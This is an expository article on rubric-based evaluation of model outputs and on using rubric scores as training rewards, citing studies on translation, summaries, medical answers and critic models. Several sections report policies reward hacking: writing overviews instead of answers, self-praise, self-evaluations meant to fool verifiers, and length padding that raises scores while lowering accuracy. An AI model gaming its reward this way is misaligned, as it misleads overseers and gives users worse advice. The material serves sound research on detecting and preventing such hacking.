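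An expert's rubric reverses the result:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water for about 20 minutes | +8 | yes | yes |
| Says to cover the burn with cling film or a clean dressing | +5 | yes | yes |
| Says when to see a doctor | +5 | yes | yes |
| Says to take off rings near the burn | +2 | yes | no |
| Recommends putting ice on the burn | −10 | yes | no |
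| **Score** | | **0.5** | **0.9** |

The positive weights add up to 20, so A scores (20 − 10)/20 and B scores 18/20. The raters still know nothing about ice, but they can see that A recommends it.

If the expert forgets the last criterion, A scores 1.0 and B still scores 0.9, so the harmful answer ranks higher. This error is more consistent than it was on the overall scale, where a rater who happened to know about ice could have marked A down. With the incomplete rubric, every careful rater gives the same four answers and wrongly ranks A above B.

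Giving a criterion too little weight has nearly the same effect. If the ice counted for −1, A would score 0.95 and still win. A criterion worded as "Contains harmful advice" would also leave raters to rely on their own knowledge again.

### Expertise and error marking in translation

A study of machine translation comes closest to showing how much a rubric adds to expertise. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues at Google Research collected new ratings of translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual competition. They used 1,418 passages translated from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English, most of them about a sentence long. For each language pair, they compared ten sets of translations. Humans produced three of the German sets and two of the English sets, and machines produced the rest.

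In a study by Freitag and colleagues, crowdworkers scored each translated passage from 0 for nonsense to 6 for perfect. Six professional translators per language pair used the same scale, and six others marked errors under a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics. This second group highlighted up to five errors per passage and gave each a type, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. A passage lost 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for a minor slip in punctuation, or 25 if it was hopelessly garbled. Freitag and colleagues tried several weights for major errors and chose 5 because it produced stable rankings that still distinguished the translations. They did not fit the weight to any independent measure of quality.

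Ten sets of translations form 45 pairs. Readers can use the published rankings to count how many pairs each group of raters ordered differently from the professionals who marked errors.

| Raters and method | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, plain scale | 4 of 45 | 18 of 45 |
| Professionals, plain scale | 1 of 45 | none, but one tie |

Nearly all of the change in ranking therefore came from replacing crowdworkers with professionals. The crowdworkers ranked one of the human translations from Chinese seventh, while both groups of professionals put the human translations in the first two places. One of the human sets for German consisted of deliberately free paraphrases. Crowdworkers ranked these fifth, while professionals ranked them third, ahead of every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers prefer literal translations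 because these are easier to check. The competition's official ranking, which used another scale and a mixed group of raters, had put the paraphrases last.

Noise may explain part of the crowdworkers' trouble, because each passage got only one rating from them but three from the professionals. In the Chinese task, the crowdworkers' average scores for eight of the ten sets were within 0.12 points of each other, so small random differences in ratings could have changed the order. The comparison between the two methods used by professionals has fewer confounding factors, although it also involves different raters.

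Freitag and colleagues report a wider gap between human and machine translations with error marking than with the plain scale. Because the two methods use different units, a fairer comparison divides the gap between the worst human set and the best machine set by each method's full range of average scores. For German, this share rises from 20% on the plain scale to 27% with error marking. For Chinese, it is 58% with both.

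Marking errors helps explain a ranking more than it changes it. Of the seven machine translation systems, eTranslation wrote the most fluent German but ranked fourth for accuracy. Marking errors by type lets a developer reward accuracy separately, whereas OpenAI's occupational experts combined accuracy and appearance in one verdict.

It is unclear whether professionals are also more accurate when they mark errors than when they use a plain scale, because Freitag and colleagues used error marking as the gold label. The human translations offer a rough independent check, since they should have been better than the machine output of 2020, and professionals ranked them first with both methods. The two methods agreed much less on individual passages, with a rank correlation of about 0.5, and the study cannot show which was right about a given passage. This disagreement matters more for training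 than the matching rankings do, because a reward model learns from judgments of individual outputs.

Freitag and colleagues did not give the error list to crowdworkers, so their study does not show whether the list can substitute for expertise. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study had a list of error types but still missed most of the factual errors. The halo effect in that study suggests that a rater's overall impression also influences their answers to individual items.

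Professional raters using the same error list differed considerably in strictness. In the Chinese task, the strictest deducted an average of 6.27 points per passage and the most lenient 3.50. This hardly affected the ranking, because each rater judged all ten translations of the same documents. When a developer compares answers scored by different raters, differences in strictness can distort the comparison.

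### Summaries and conversations in small parts

Lay raters agree with each other much more when checklist items name specific content. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) broke reference summaries of news articles and conversations into single facts. Crowdworkers marked which of these facts appeared in a machine's summary, and the summary's score was the share they found. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.75. Workers from the same pool also rated whole summaries of some of the news articles from 1 to 5. Their agreement was 0.22 when they judged a summary against the article and 0.27 against the reference summary.

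A more serious problem than low agreement was that the overall ratings barely depended on the article being summarised. Liu and colleagues also had workers rate summaries without seeing the article, and the ranking of twelve summarisation systems hardly changed. The systems' average ratings with and without the article had a correlation of 0.93. The ratings with the article had a correlation of 0.88 with summary length. The workers were apparently rewarding a kind of text they liked, regardless of the article. In a separate comparison of four systems, GPT-3's summaries got the highest overall rating but contained the smallest share of the reference facts, 27%.

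GPT-3's summaries scored low on the facts, but they were not necessarily wrong. They may have included other facts that were just as important. The method also has a gap much like the missing criterion about ice. It counts only the listed facts that are present, so a summary that includes all of them and an invented quotation gets full marks, and the raters will agree about it. Liu and colleagues caution that high agreement does not necessarily mean correctness.

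*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) had raters look for false statements directly. The raters, freelancers with relevant experience, assessed 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical articles. For each summary, three raters either scored the whole text or judged whether the source supported each clause. The clause-by-clause score was the share of supported clauses. On a 100-point scale, the average standard deviation between raters was 14.0 for whole-text scores and 7.8 for clause-by-clause scores. For the stories alone, the figures were 18.5 and 6.8.

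Some of this improvement would occur even if raters judged no more accurately. Suppose raters mark each clause as unsupported at random, with probability 0.2. The standard deviation is 40 points for a single clause but only 8 points for the average of 25 clauses, so the raters agree closely on the score even though they are guessing about every clause. Both methods also ranked the sources of the summaries in the same order.

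Krishna and colleagues tested raters' accuracy separately. They altered 50 clauses, by swapping names or reversing the meaning, and left 50 others alone. Raters judged 93% of the clauses correctly. This is high, but no one rated whole summaries containing the same errors, so the test does not show how much judging clause by clause helped. A swapped name is also probably easier to catch than an error that has survived RLHF.

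Highlighting the relevant sentences in the source did not make these raters more accurate, but it saved time at the start. With hand-picked highlights, they spent about 60 seconds on each of the first five clauses, compared with 116 seconds without. These raters could read the whole source, but under a three-minute limit like the one Wen and colleagues imposed, the time saved might have improved accuracy.

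Averaging scores over clauses can also hide a serious error. A summary with one false clause in 25 scores 96%, and a developer who approves anything above 90% will approve it. If a single false clause makes an output wrong, the scoring rule has to reject any output in which a rater finds one.

DeepMind applied the same idea to conversations with its chatbot Sparrow. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), raters judged one rule at a time, so a helpful tone elsewhere in the reply does not cancel out a broken rule. As with any rubric, this method does not cover harm that no rule mentions.

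### How far experts agree on the criteria

Experts can disagree about whether a criterion belongs in a rubric and about whether an answer meets it. They mostly agree on the first question. Independent experts endorsed 93.9% of the criteria that Akyürek and colleagues showed them, which leaves about one disputed criterion per rubric, given an average of about 18. But the experts only judged whether the listed criteria were valid, so the figure is weak evidence about what the rubrics left out.

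For *ProfBench* (2025), Wang, Jung and colleagues at NVIDIA recruited 38 people with doctorates, business degrees or comparable experience to write 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. These experts wrote around 15 to 60 criteria per task and justified each one. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. This suggests that the reviewing was useful, but also that a qualified author working alone would leave many faults in a rubric. HealthBench is far larger, with 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, according to Akyürek and colleagues.

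Agreement on whether an answer meets a criterion varies widely between studies. When experts working with Wang and colleagues repeated 1,127 such verdicts, agreement was 0.912 on a scale that corrects for chance. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), two groups separately judged the work of AI agents and agreed on 90.4% of criteria, or 0.808 after correcting for chance. Lawyers and finance professionals working with Akyürek and colleagues reached only 0.589 when they graded answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the answers met about half the criteria, that corresponds to raw agreement of 79%, or about one disagreement in every five verdicts.

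The wording of the criteria may explain part of the difference. One criterion in the finance tasks of Wang and colleagues requires the response to state that vaccines are among the most successful and cost-effective health investments, so a rater only has to find that statement. A criterion in the liquidity rubric, that the response "explicitly defines a single point of failure to be used everywhere", is open to interpretation. The psychiatrists, who agreed poorly, had to judge how good a response was in some respect.

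Raters can agree closely on individual criteria and still make the same mistakes. When the two groups who judged the AI agents' work disagreed, the researchers rechecked the evidence and decided the gold label themselves. This recheck would miss an error if both groups misread a long record of an agent's actions in the same way, because their verdicts would match.

### Wrong approvals and wrong rejections

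Few studies, even from 2025 and 2026, appear to test directly whether a rubric makes people approve fewer wrong outputs. Zhang and colleagues ran a small related test in which two annotators used rubrics to judge 100 pairs of responses. The annotators picked the better response in 92% of pairs with human-written rubrics and in 61% with model-written ones, while guessing would give 50%. The pairs came from a benchmark that deliberately includes cases where the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confident, which are the kinds of cues that mislead raters.

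The 31-point difference shows how much a rubric's content matters. With a poor rubric, people did only somewhat better than chance. But the test had no condition without a rubric, so it does not show how much the good rubrics helped. Its gold label was human preference, not correctness. And because people chose between two responses, the test does not give a false positive rate.

A longer checklist can reduce wrong approvals simply by making raters stricter. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) reports this effect for AI judges that checked whether summaries were consistent with their sources. Without a checklist, the judges approved 24.0% of inconsistent summaries and rejected 8.9% of consistent ones. With ten generic checks, they approved 16.4% of inconsistent summaries and rejected 23.3% of consistent ones. If half the summaries are consistent, the checks raise the share of approved summaries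 that are consistent from 79% to 82%, but they also raise the overall error rate from 16% to 20%.

If an output must pass every item on a checklist, each added item gives human raters another chance to catch an error, but also to reject a correct answer. Suppose a rater wrongly fails a sound output on any one item 3% of the time, independently for each item. A sound output would then pass all ten items on a ten-item checklist with probability 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%.

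A badly chosen rubric item causes wrong rejections even when the judge applies it exactly as written. In the question-answering part of *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, one item prohibited conclusions that go beyond what the source directly supports. More than half of the 40 answers that human annotators had accepted as faithful failed this item. The questions required combining several passages, and the item penalised the light synthesis this involved.

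## Rubrics scored by models as a training reward

A rubric can also serve directly as the reward in training, but people cannot score answers against it fast enough. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) went through 12,519 medical prompts five times and sampled 16 answers to each prompt every time. This produced about a million answers, each to be checked against about 26 criteria on average. Developers therefore use a verifier, a language model that reads the prompt, the answer and the rubric and decides whether the answer meets each criterion.

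Rubrics are attractive mainly because they extend this kind of training to tasks that can't be checked automatically. In mathematics and programming, a developer can reward a model when its final answer matches the reference answer or its code passes a set of tests. Medical advice has no such check, but an expert or a model can write a rubric for it. Rubrics can also supplement automatic checks, because a correct final answer doesn't show that the reasoning was sound. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining rubric scores with automatic checks worked better than using either alone.

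### From yes-or-no verdicts to an update of the policy

Let w be the weight of a criterion, and let g be 1 if the verifier judges that the criterion holds for the answer and 0 if not. Mahmoud and colleagues define the reward as

R = [ sum of w · g over criteria with w > 0 + sum of |w| · (1 − g) over criteria with w < 0 ] / (sum of |w| over all criteria).

An answer gets a criterion's positive weight if it contains what the criterion asks for, and the absolute value of a negative weight if it avoids the fault. The reward is the sum of these points divided by the sum of the absolute weights, so it lies between 0 and 1. In the burn example, the absolute weights add up to 30. Answer A, which recommends ice, gets 20/30, or 0.67. Answer B, which leaves out the rings, gets (18 + 10)/30, or 0.93.

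Under the HealthBench formula, the same answers scored 0.5 and 0.9. If P is the sum of the positive weights, N the total size of the negative weights and s the HealthBench score, then the score here is R = (P · s + N)/(P + N). The two formulas therefore rank answers to any one prompt identically. Their zero points differ, so an empty answer scores 0 under the HealthBench formula but 0.33 here, where it gets credit for not recommending ice.

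This difference disappears in the usual training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, GRPO draws a group of answers from the policy and gives answer i the advantage

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Adding the same number to all the rewards for a prompt, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged.

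The division also has a drawback. When answers are otherwise tied, a single wrong verdict on a minor criterion can determine what the policy learns from the prompt. Suppose that 16 answers to the burn question are equal, except that the verifier credits four of them with advice about rings. Those four get an advantage of about 1.73 and the other twelve about −0.58. These numbers would be the same if the criterion had a weight of 10 rather than 2, or if the verifier had given the four credits by mistake.

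### Gains over ratings without a rubric

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the rubrics from reference answers, and GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards. In the baseline, the reward was GPT-4o-mini's rating of each answer from 1 to 10, given without a rubric. Training with rubrics produced relative gains over this baseline of up to 31% on HealthBench, which uses physician-written criteria, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the *GPQA* questions.

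In the best variant, GPT-4o-mini received the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10, instead of separate verdicts to be combined in a weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues found the weighted sum easier to interpret but brittle. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

A smaller experiment used about 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing. It allows a comparison of the information given to the judge during training.

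| What the judge saw besides the prompt and the answer | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone accounts for about 8 of the 12 points between the first row and the last, and the rubric adds about 4 more. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the knowledge in the reference.

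GPT-4o-mini also graded the answers in the final tests, so some of the improvement on HealthBench may come from answers that suit this judge. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more convincing, because its multiple-choice questions have known answers.

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), used checklists to teach a model to follow instructions. They took 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots. For each one, several small models wrote responses of varying quality, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, made a checklist of the ways a response could fail and gave each item a weight from 0 to 100. It then scored responses on each item from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 attempts. When a program could check an item exactly, such as whether a response contained a keyword, they averaged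 the program's result with the model's score.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on preference pairs rather than with GRPO. They drew two responses per instruction, kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one checklist item, and trained the model to prefer the response with the higher weighted score. The baselines used the same procedure but picked the preferred response differently. One used Skywork, a leading reward model, and another used the same 72B judge without a checklist.

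| Benchmark | Before training | Skywork reward model | Judge without checklist | Judge with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, average | 77.3 | 76.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 44.8 | 28.8 | 36.2 |

Only the checklist improved the model on all five benchmarks. Adding the checklist to the same judge gave better results on every benchmark, and this is the cleanest comparison because the judge did not change. Skywork did better than the checklist on the two benchmarks of general conversation, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. The first three benchmarks measure whether a response follows its instructions and the last two measure how often a judge prefers it, but none measures whether its factual claims are true.

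Checklist scores trained a model to follow instructions better than reward models did, even though they were less accurate at identifying the better of two responses. On the difficult conversations in RewardBench, a test set for reward models, the better response received the higher checklist score 80.7% of the time, compared with 89.9% for the Skywork reward model.

In an early version of the method, the policy sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself, and the overview apparently satisfied the checklist. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward without achieving what it was meant to measure. Viswanathan and colleagues then added a maximum-weight item to every checklist, requiring the response to address the request directly and without off-topic material.

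### Credit for criteria that an answer does not meet

Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two ways a rubric-based reward can fail. The model scoring the answer may mark a criterion as met when it isn't, or the rubric may leave out something that matters.

To find the verifier's errors, they ran the same training in medicine and in science, once with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. They compared both verifiers' verdicts with those of a panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which saw the same answers and rubrics but had no part in the training. On answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before this training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both fields. Most of GPT-4o-mini's errors were credits for criteria the answer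 had not met, which made up 10.3% of all its medical verdicts and 19.8% of its science verdicts.

Every 25 training steps, they looked for new credits, meaning criteria that the verifier credited at this checkpoint but not at the previous one. Let N be 1 for a new credit and 0 otherwise, and let J be 1 if all three panel models reject the criterion. Then

exploitation rate = (sum of w · N · J) / (sum of w · N),

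taken over all criteria of 300 test prompts. It is the share, by weight, of the policy's latest gains that the panel unanimously considers false.

| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with GPT-4o-mini, about two thirds of the new credits in medicine were false. The pattern was similar when the policy had 14 or 32 billion parameters instead of seven. This rate is an imperfect measure of what the policy is learning, because some new credits are only chance differences between two sampled answers. But such differences also occur with GPT-OSS-120B, where the rate didn't climb.

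Training with GPT-4o-mini as the grader helped at first. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38, then stalled and slipped to 0.36, while GPT-4o-mini's own scores kept rising. On HealthBench, the model improved from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. A developer who watched only the training reward would keep training long after the benefit had stopped.

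GPT-5.4 described the cause of each of the 53,447 false credits, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. Three kinds of failure were about equally common:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. It might name two symptoms when the criterion required three.
- In 34.6%, the verifier treated something the answer merely implied as if the answer had stated it.
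- In 29.4%, the verifier accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions. Splitting criteria so that each tests only one thing, as Akyürek and colleagues required of their experts, should remove much of the first kind. It would help less with the other two, which come from reading a single claim loosely.

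The panel is a better grader than either verifier, but its grades are not ground truth. Its members agreed with the majority of the other two on 95 to 97% of criteria. They scored 79 to 81 out of 100 against human experts' pass-or-fail labels, measured by macro-F1, which gives passes and failures equal weight. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 on the same labels and GPT-4o-mini 75 to 76. Mahmoud and colleagues note that human graders agree with each other about as well as the panel agrees with them. Still, the models agree with one another more than with the experts, so the panel probably shares some errors with the verifiers. The expert labels also covered answers from older GPT-4 models, not from a policy trained against a verifier.

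### Planting a bias in the verifier

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which errors of the verifier a policy will find. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test bed called CHERRL in which they plant the error themselves. One judge scores the answer against the rubric. A second judge looks only for a chosen feature, and the policy's reward is

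clean score + 0.5 · b,

where b is 1 if the feature is present. The features were specific words, blessing phrases, praise of the answer by the answer itself, and a particular layout. Because CHERRL records the clean score separately, researchers can see when the reward and the quality part ways.

The policy, Qwen3-4B, learned to exploit the bias in six of eight combinations of feature and dataset, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. The timing seems to depend on whether the feature initially accompanied good answers. On an instruction-following dataset, the favoured words appeared slightly more often in successful answers (an odds ratio of 1.09), and exploitation began at step 116. Self-praise was rarer in successful answers (0.53), and exploitation didn't begin until step 478. Six runs are limited evidence, but the pattern fits the reweighting formula, in which a trait spreads faster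 the more strongly it correlates with reward. If it holds, policies would tend to exploit first the biases that are hardest to tell from quality, such as a preference for thorough-looking answers.

The model lost a good deal of ability when it exploited the planted bias. Training without a planted bias raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. The bonus of 0.5 is large, however, since Wang, Hao and colleagues counted an answer as successful if its clean score was above 0.5. Real verifiers usually have weaker but more numerous biases, so the losses in CHERRL are a poor guide to how much ability a model would lose with a real verifier.

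### Answers that satisfy the rubric but are worse

A verifier that applied every criterion correctly would still miss whatever the rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this by comparing answers from the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B with answers from the same model before training. The three panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the earlier answers on 78.4% when they judged the same pairs without it.

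In the second condition, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality, rated without the rubric | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the mix of criteria in the rubrics is responsible. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewards an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting, while 8.6% depends on the absence of errors or other faults. During training, the answers went from meeting 27.6% of the "include" criteria to meeting 42.5%, but from 51.6% of the criteria about faults to 49.6%. They also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

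Factual correctness fell by 0.85 on a scale that counts false claims, where a 5 stands for one or two and a 3 for three or four. The drop corresponds to somewhat less than one additional false claim per answer, in answers almost three times as long. When Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same prompts through training, answers that met more of the "include" criteria contained more false claims, but the proportion of false claims was no higher. If 5% of a model's claims are wrong, an answer with 15 claims has a 54% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with 40 claims has an 87% chance. A user who acts on a single piece of medical advice is worse off with the longer answer, even if the model is no less reliable claim by claim.

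The reversal also came partly from the judges' instructions, which were to rate an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. This standard is defensible for medicine, but it is nearly the opposite of what the rubrics reward, so some disagreement was certain. No human raters compared the answers. A largely automatic process, rather than experts, generated the rubrics from reference responses, and a physician might have included more criteria about errors.

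HealthBench offers a partial check, because 22.5% of the weight in its rubrics concerns faults. On its prompts, the same trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Excluding ties, a majority of the judges preferred the trained model on 68% of prompts when they had the rubric, and the untrained model on 57% when they did not. The conflict is therefore milder on HealthBench, but it remains. Since both the prompts and the rubrics changed, and the model had not trained on HealthBench, this does not establish that a better balance of criteria would have prevented the decline. Testing that would require training on reweighted rubrics, which Mahmoud and colleagues leave to future work. They also ran each training configuration only once.

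A higher HealthBench score shows that a model meets more of the listed criteria, but judges without the list may still find its answers worse. This applies to the HealthBench gains reported by Gunjal and colleagues and to those of Mahmoud and colleagues' models.

### Making the reward harder to exploit

Using a stronger verifier is the simplest repair, though a more expensive one. It lowered exploitation rates and reduced the damage to overall quality. Overall ratings given without a rubric fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, but by 0.95 and 0.31 with GPT-OSS-120B. Even in science, the trained model's answers won only 37.6% of comparisons with the untrained model's.

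A developer who has to use a cheap verifier can still stop training before the answers get worse. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for when to stop that needs no second judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those answers are under the policy when the rubric is removed. This gap closes as the policy learns to meet the rubrics. In all four main runs, it followed the panel's reward closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. Stopping there had only a modest benefit, however. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, training to the end lowered the panel's reward by at most about 0.02 from its peak, on a scale from 0 to 1.

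In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) change the reward by removing a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that no criterion earns credit every time. Within a step, all answers to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, so they remain comparable.

Their explanation compares answers that do well for different reasons. For one answer and one criterion, let δ be the verdict minus the group's average verdict. If each criterion drops out with probability f, the answer's lead over its group, before GRPO's division, has

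mean (1 − f) · (sum of w · δ) and variance f(1 − f) · (sum of w² · δ²).

An answer that leads by one point on each of ten criteria and an answer that leads by ten points on a single criterion both lead by 10 points under the full rubric. With f = 0.5, both lead by 5 on average, but the standard deviation is 1.6 for the first and 5 for the second, because the second keeps either all of its lead or none of it at each step. The policy therefore receives a noisier signal about tricks that satisfy a single criterion than about broad improvement. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as intuition and do not claim to have established the mechanism.

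They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade answers to prompts from other benchmarks. The table gives results for the largest model, which has eight billion parameters. A false credit is a criterion that GPT-4o-mini accepts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejects.

| Benchmark and reward | Best score in training | Average score, steps 400–600 | False credits, share of all criteria |
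|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% |
| HealthBench-Hard, about half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% |
| ResearchQA, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| ResearchQA, about half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% |

Dropout slows the decline but does not prevent it. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with dropout. The two peak scores are close, so a developer who can check with the stronger judge and stop at the peak would gain little from dropout. Dropout is more useful to a developer who cannot tell when the peak has passed. Removing about 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than removing none, and so did a rival method that gives more weight to the criteria on which answers differ most.

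Dropping criteria at random works less well when some are near-duplicates. If two criteria reward the same tidy layout and each is dropped independently half the time, both are absent in only a quarter of the steps. Dropping similar criteria together raises this share to half, and doing so improved the scores further in both fields and at every model size. All these comparisons rest on one run per condition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded with rubrics, so the gains concern false credits and do not show whether the answers improved in ways the rubrics do not mention.

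### Repairing the rubric

There is little evidence that adding negative criteria would fix rubrics that reward inclusion too heavily. Gunjal and colleagues trained with and without the negative criteria, or "pitfalls", in their machine-written rubrics and got the same HealthBench score, 37.2%. They suggest that models are bad at anticipating which mistakes a policy will make. Some of the pitfalls also penalized omissions, so they rewarded inclusion just as the positive criteria did. For example, a rubric about treating a patient's acidosis lists as a pitfall that the response "does not mention the risks" of correcting it too quickly.

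Negative criteria may work better when they target a fault someone has already seen. Viswanathan and colleagues added their item against overviews in response to a failure they had observed. Mahmoud and colleagues cite similar work by He and colleagues, who noticed policies writing long evaluations of their own answers to fool the verifier and proposed criteria against this. Mahmoud and colleagues' own training rubrics had no negative weights, so their experiments cannot show how much such criteria help.

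Rubrics need to be updated during training to catch faults that appear only then. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues develop new criteria while the policy trains, by comparing pairs of responses. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, they argue that a rubric written beforehand can miss behaviour that emerges later. Mahmoud and colleagues kept their own rubrics fixed, so it is unknown whether updating them would have prevented the decline in the medical runs.

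*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to find gaps in a rubric before training starts. Its method, RubricArmor, has a model write a deliberately bad answer that meets every criterion. For example, if a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris, an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. If a separate check confirms that the fault is real and serious, the model revises the rubric. It keeps the revision only if the bad answer now fails a criterion and a review finds the other valid criteria intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

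The RubricArmor paper measured rubric quality by how often the better of two responses got the higher score, averaged over nine test sets. Rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question reached 70.1%, the best competing method 74.0%, and RubricArmor 77.1%. RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 71.7% when the model only described possible faults instead of writing out the bad answers. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, averaging 4.7 criteria instead of 4.4 on one group of test sets, so the gain came from better criteria.

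Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three small models with rubrics for 2,000 prompts. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 28.9% before training, 30.2% after training with the directly written rubrics and 33.6% after training with RubricArmor. The adjustment matters because unneeded length was the clearest form of reward hacking Mahmoud and colleagues saw. But the measures are again based on a model's preferences, and the study did not track false credits or factual errors during training.

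The same model also wrote the bad answers, confirmed the faults and repaired the rubrics. That works for facts any current model has learned, such as the location of Paris. A model that had not learned that ice can injure a burn would probably not write the answer that exposes the missing criterion, or might fail to confirm the fault when checking it.

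## Critic models that point raters to errors

A critic model comments on the faults in one answer, for instance that a function crashes when a list is empty, whereas a rubric lists what any answer to the prompt should contain. The rater checks the critic's comments before giving a verdict. Critics are meant for raters who could recognise an error but lack the time to find it.

### Checking a fault instead of finding it

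A careful rater has to check all of an answer before approving it, but can reject it after confirming one fault. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that sorts a long list of words. Checking the whole list takes a while, but if a critique names two neighbouring words in the wrong order, anyone can confirm the error at a glance. When a critic reports no fault, the rater learns much less, because the critic may have missed one.

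The benefit also depends on how well raters check the comments. Let d be the share of wrong outputs in which the critic reports a real fault, and v the probability that a rater accepts such a report. Let h be the share of correct outputs in which the critic raises a false alarm, meaning it reports a fault that isn't there, and e the probability that a rater believes it. If the critic's hits are independent of what raters catch on their own, the false positive rate f and the false negative rate n become

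f′ = f(1 − dv) and n′ = n + (1 − n)he.

In the earlier example, f = 0.65 and n = 0.2. Adding a hypothetical critic with d = 0.5 and h = 0.3 lowers f to 0.36 and raises n to 0.25 if raters accept 90% of its true reports and 20% of its false alarms. If half the outputs are correct, the raters' error rate falls from 42.5% to 30%. It falls only to 40% if they accept 60% of all reports, true or false.

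Raters can struggle to check a critic's claims about obscure details. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which OpenAI's critic, CriticGPT, reviews a short encryption program. One comment warns that the program imports a library under a name that an outdated, insecure library also uses. Another warns that the program ignores the tag that would reveal tampering with a message. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments on this program is a false alarm. A rater who doesn't know the library would have to look it up to find out which comments are wrong.

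The premise also holds less well when a fault has no single location. CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quoted passage, but a complex bug can arise from many lines that each look fine, a case that McAleese and colleagues did not investigate. For some questions, checking a critique is as hard as judging the answer. Saunders and colleagues mention climate change, where a critique may raise an economic question whose answer itself depends on the effects of climate change.

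### Suggested critiques of summaries

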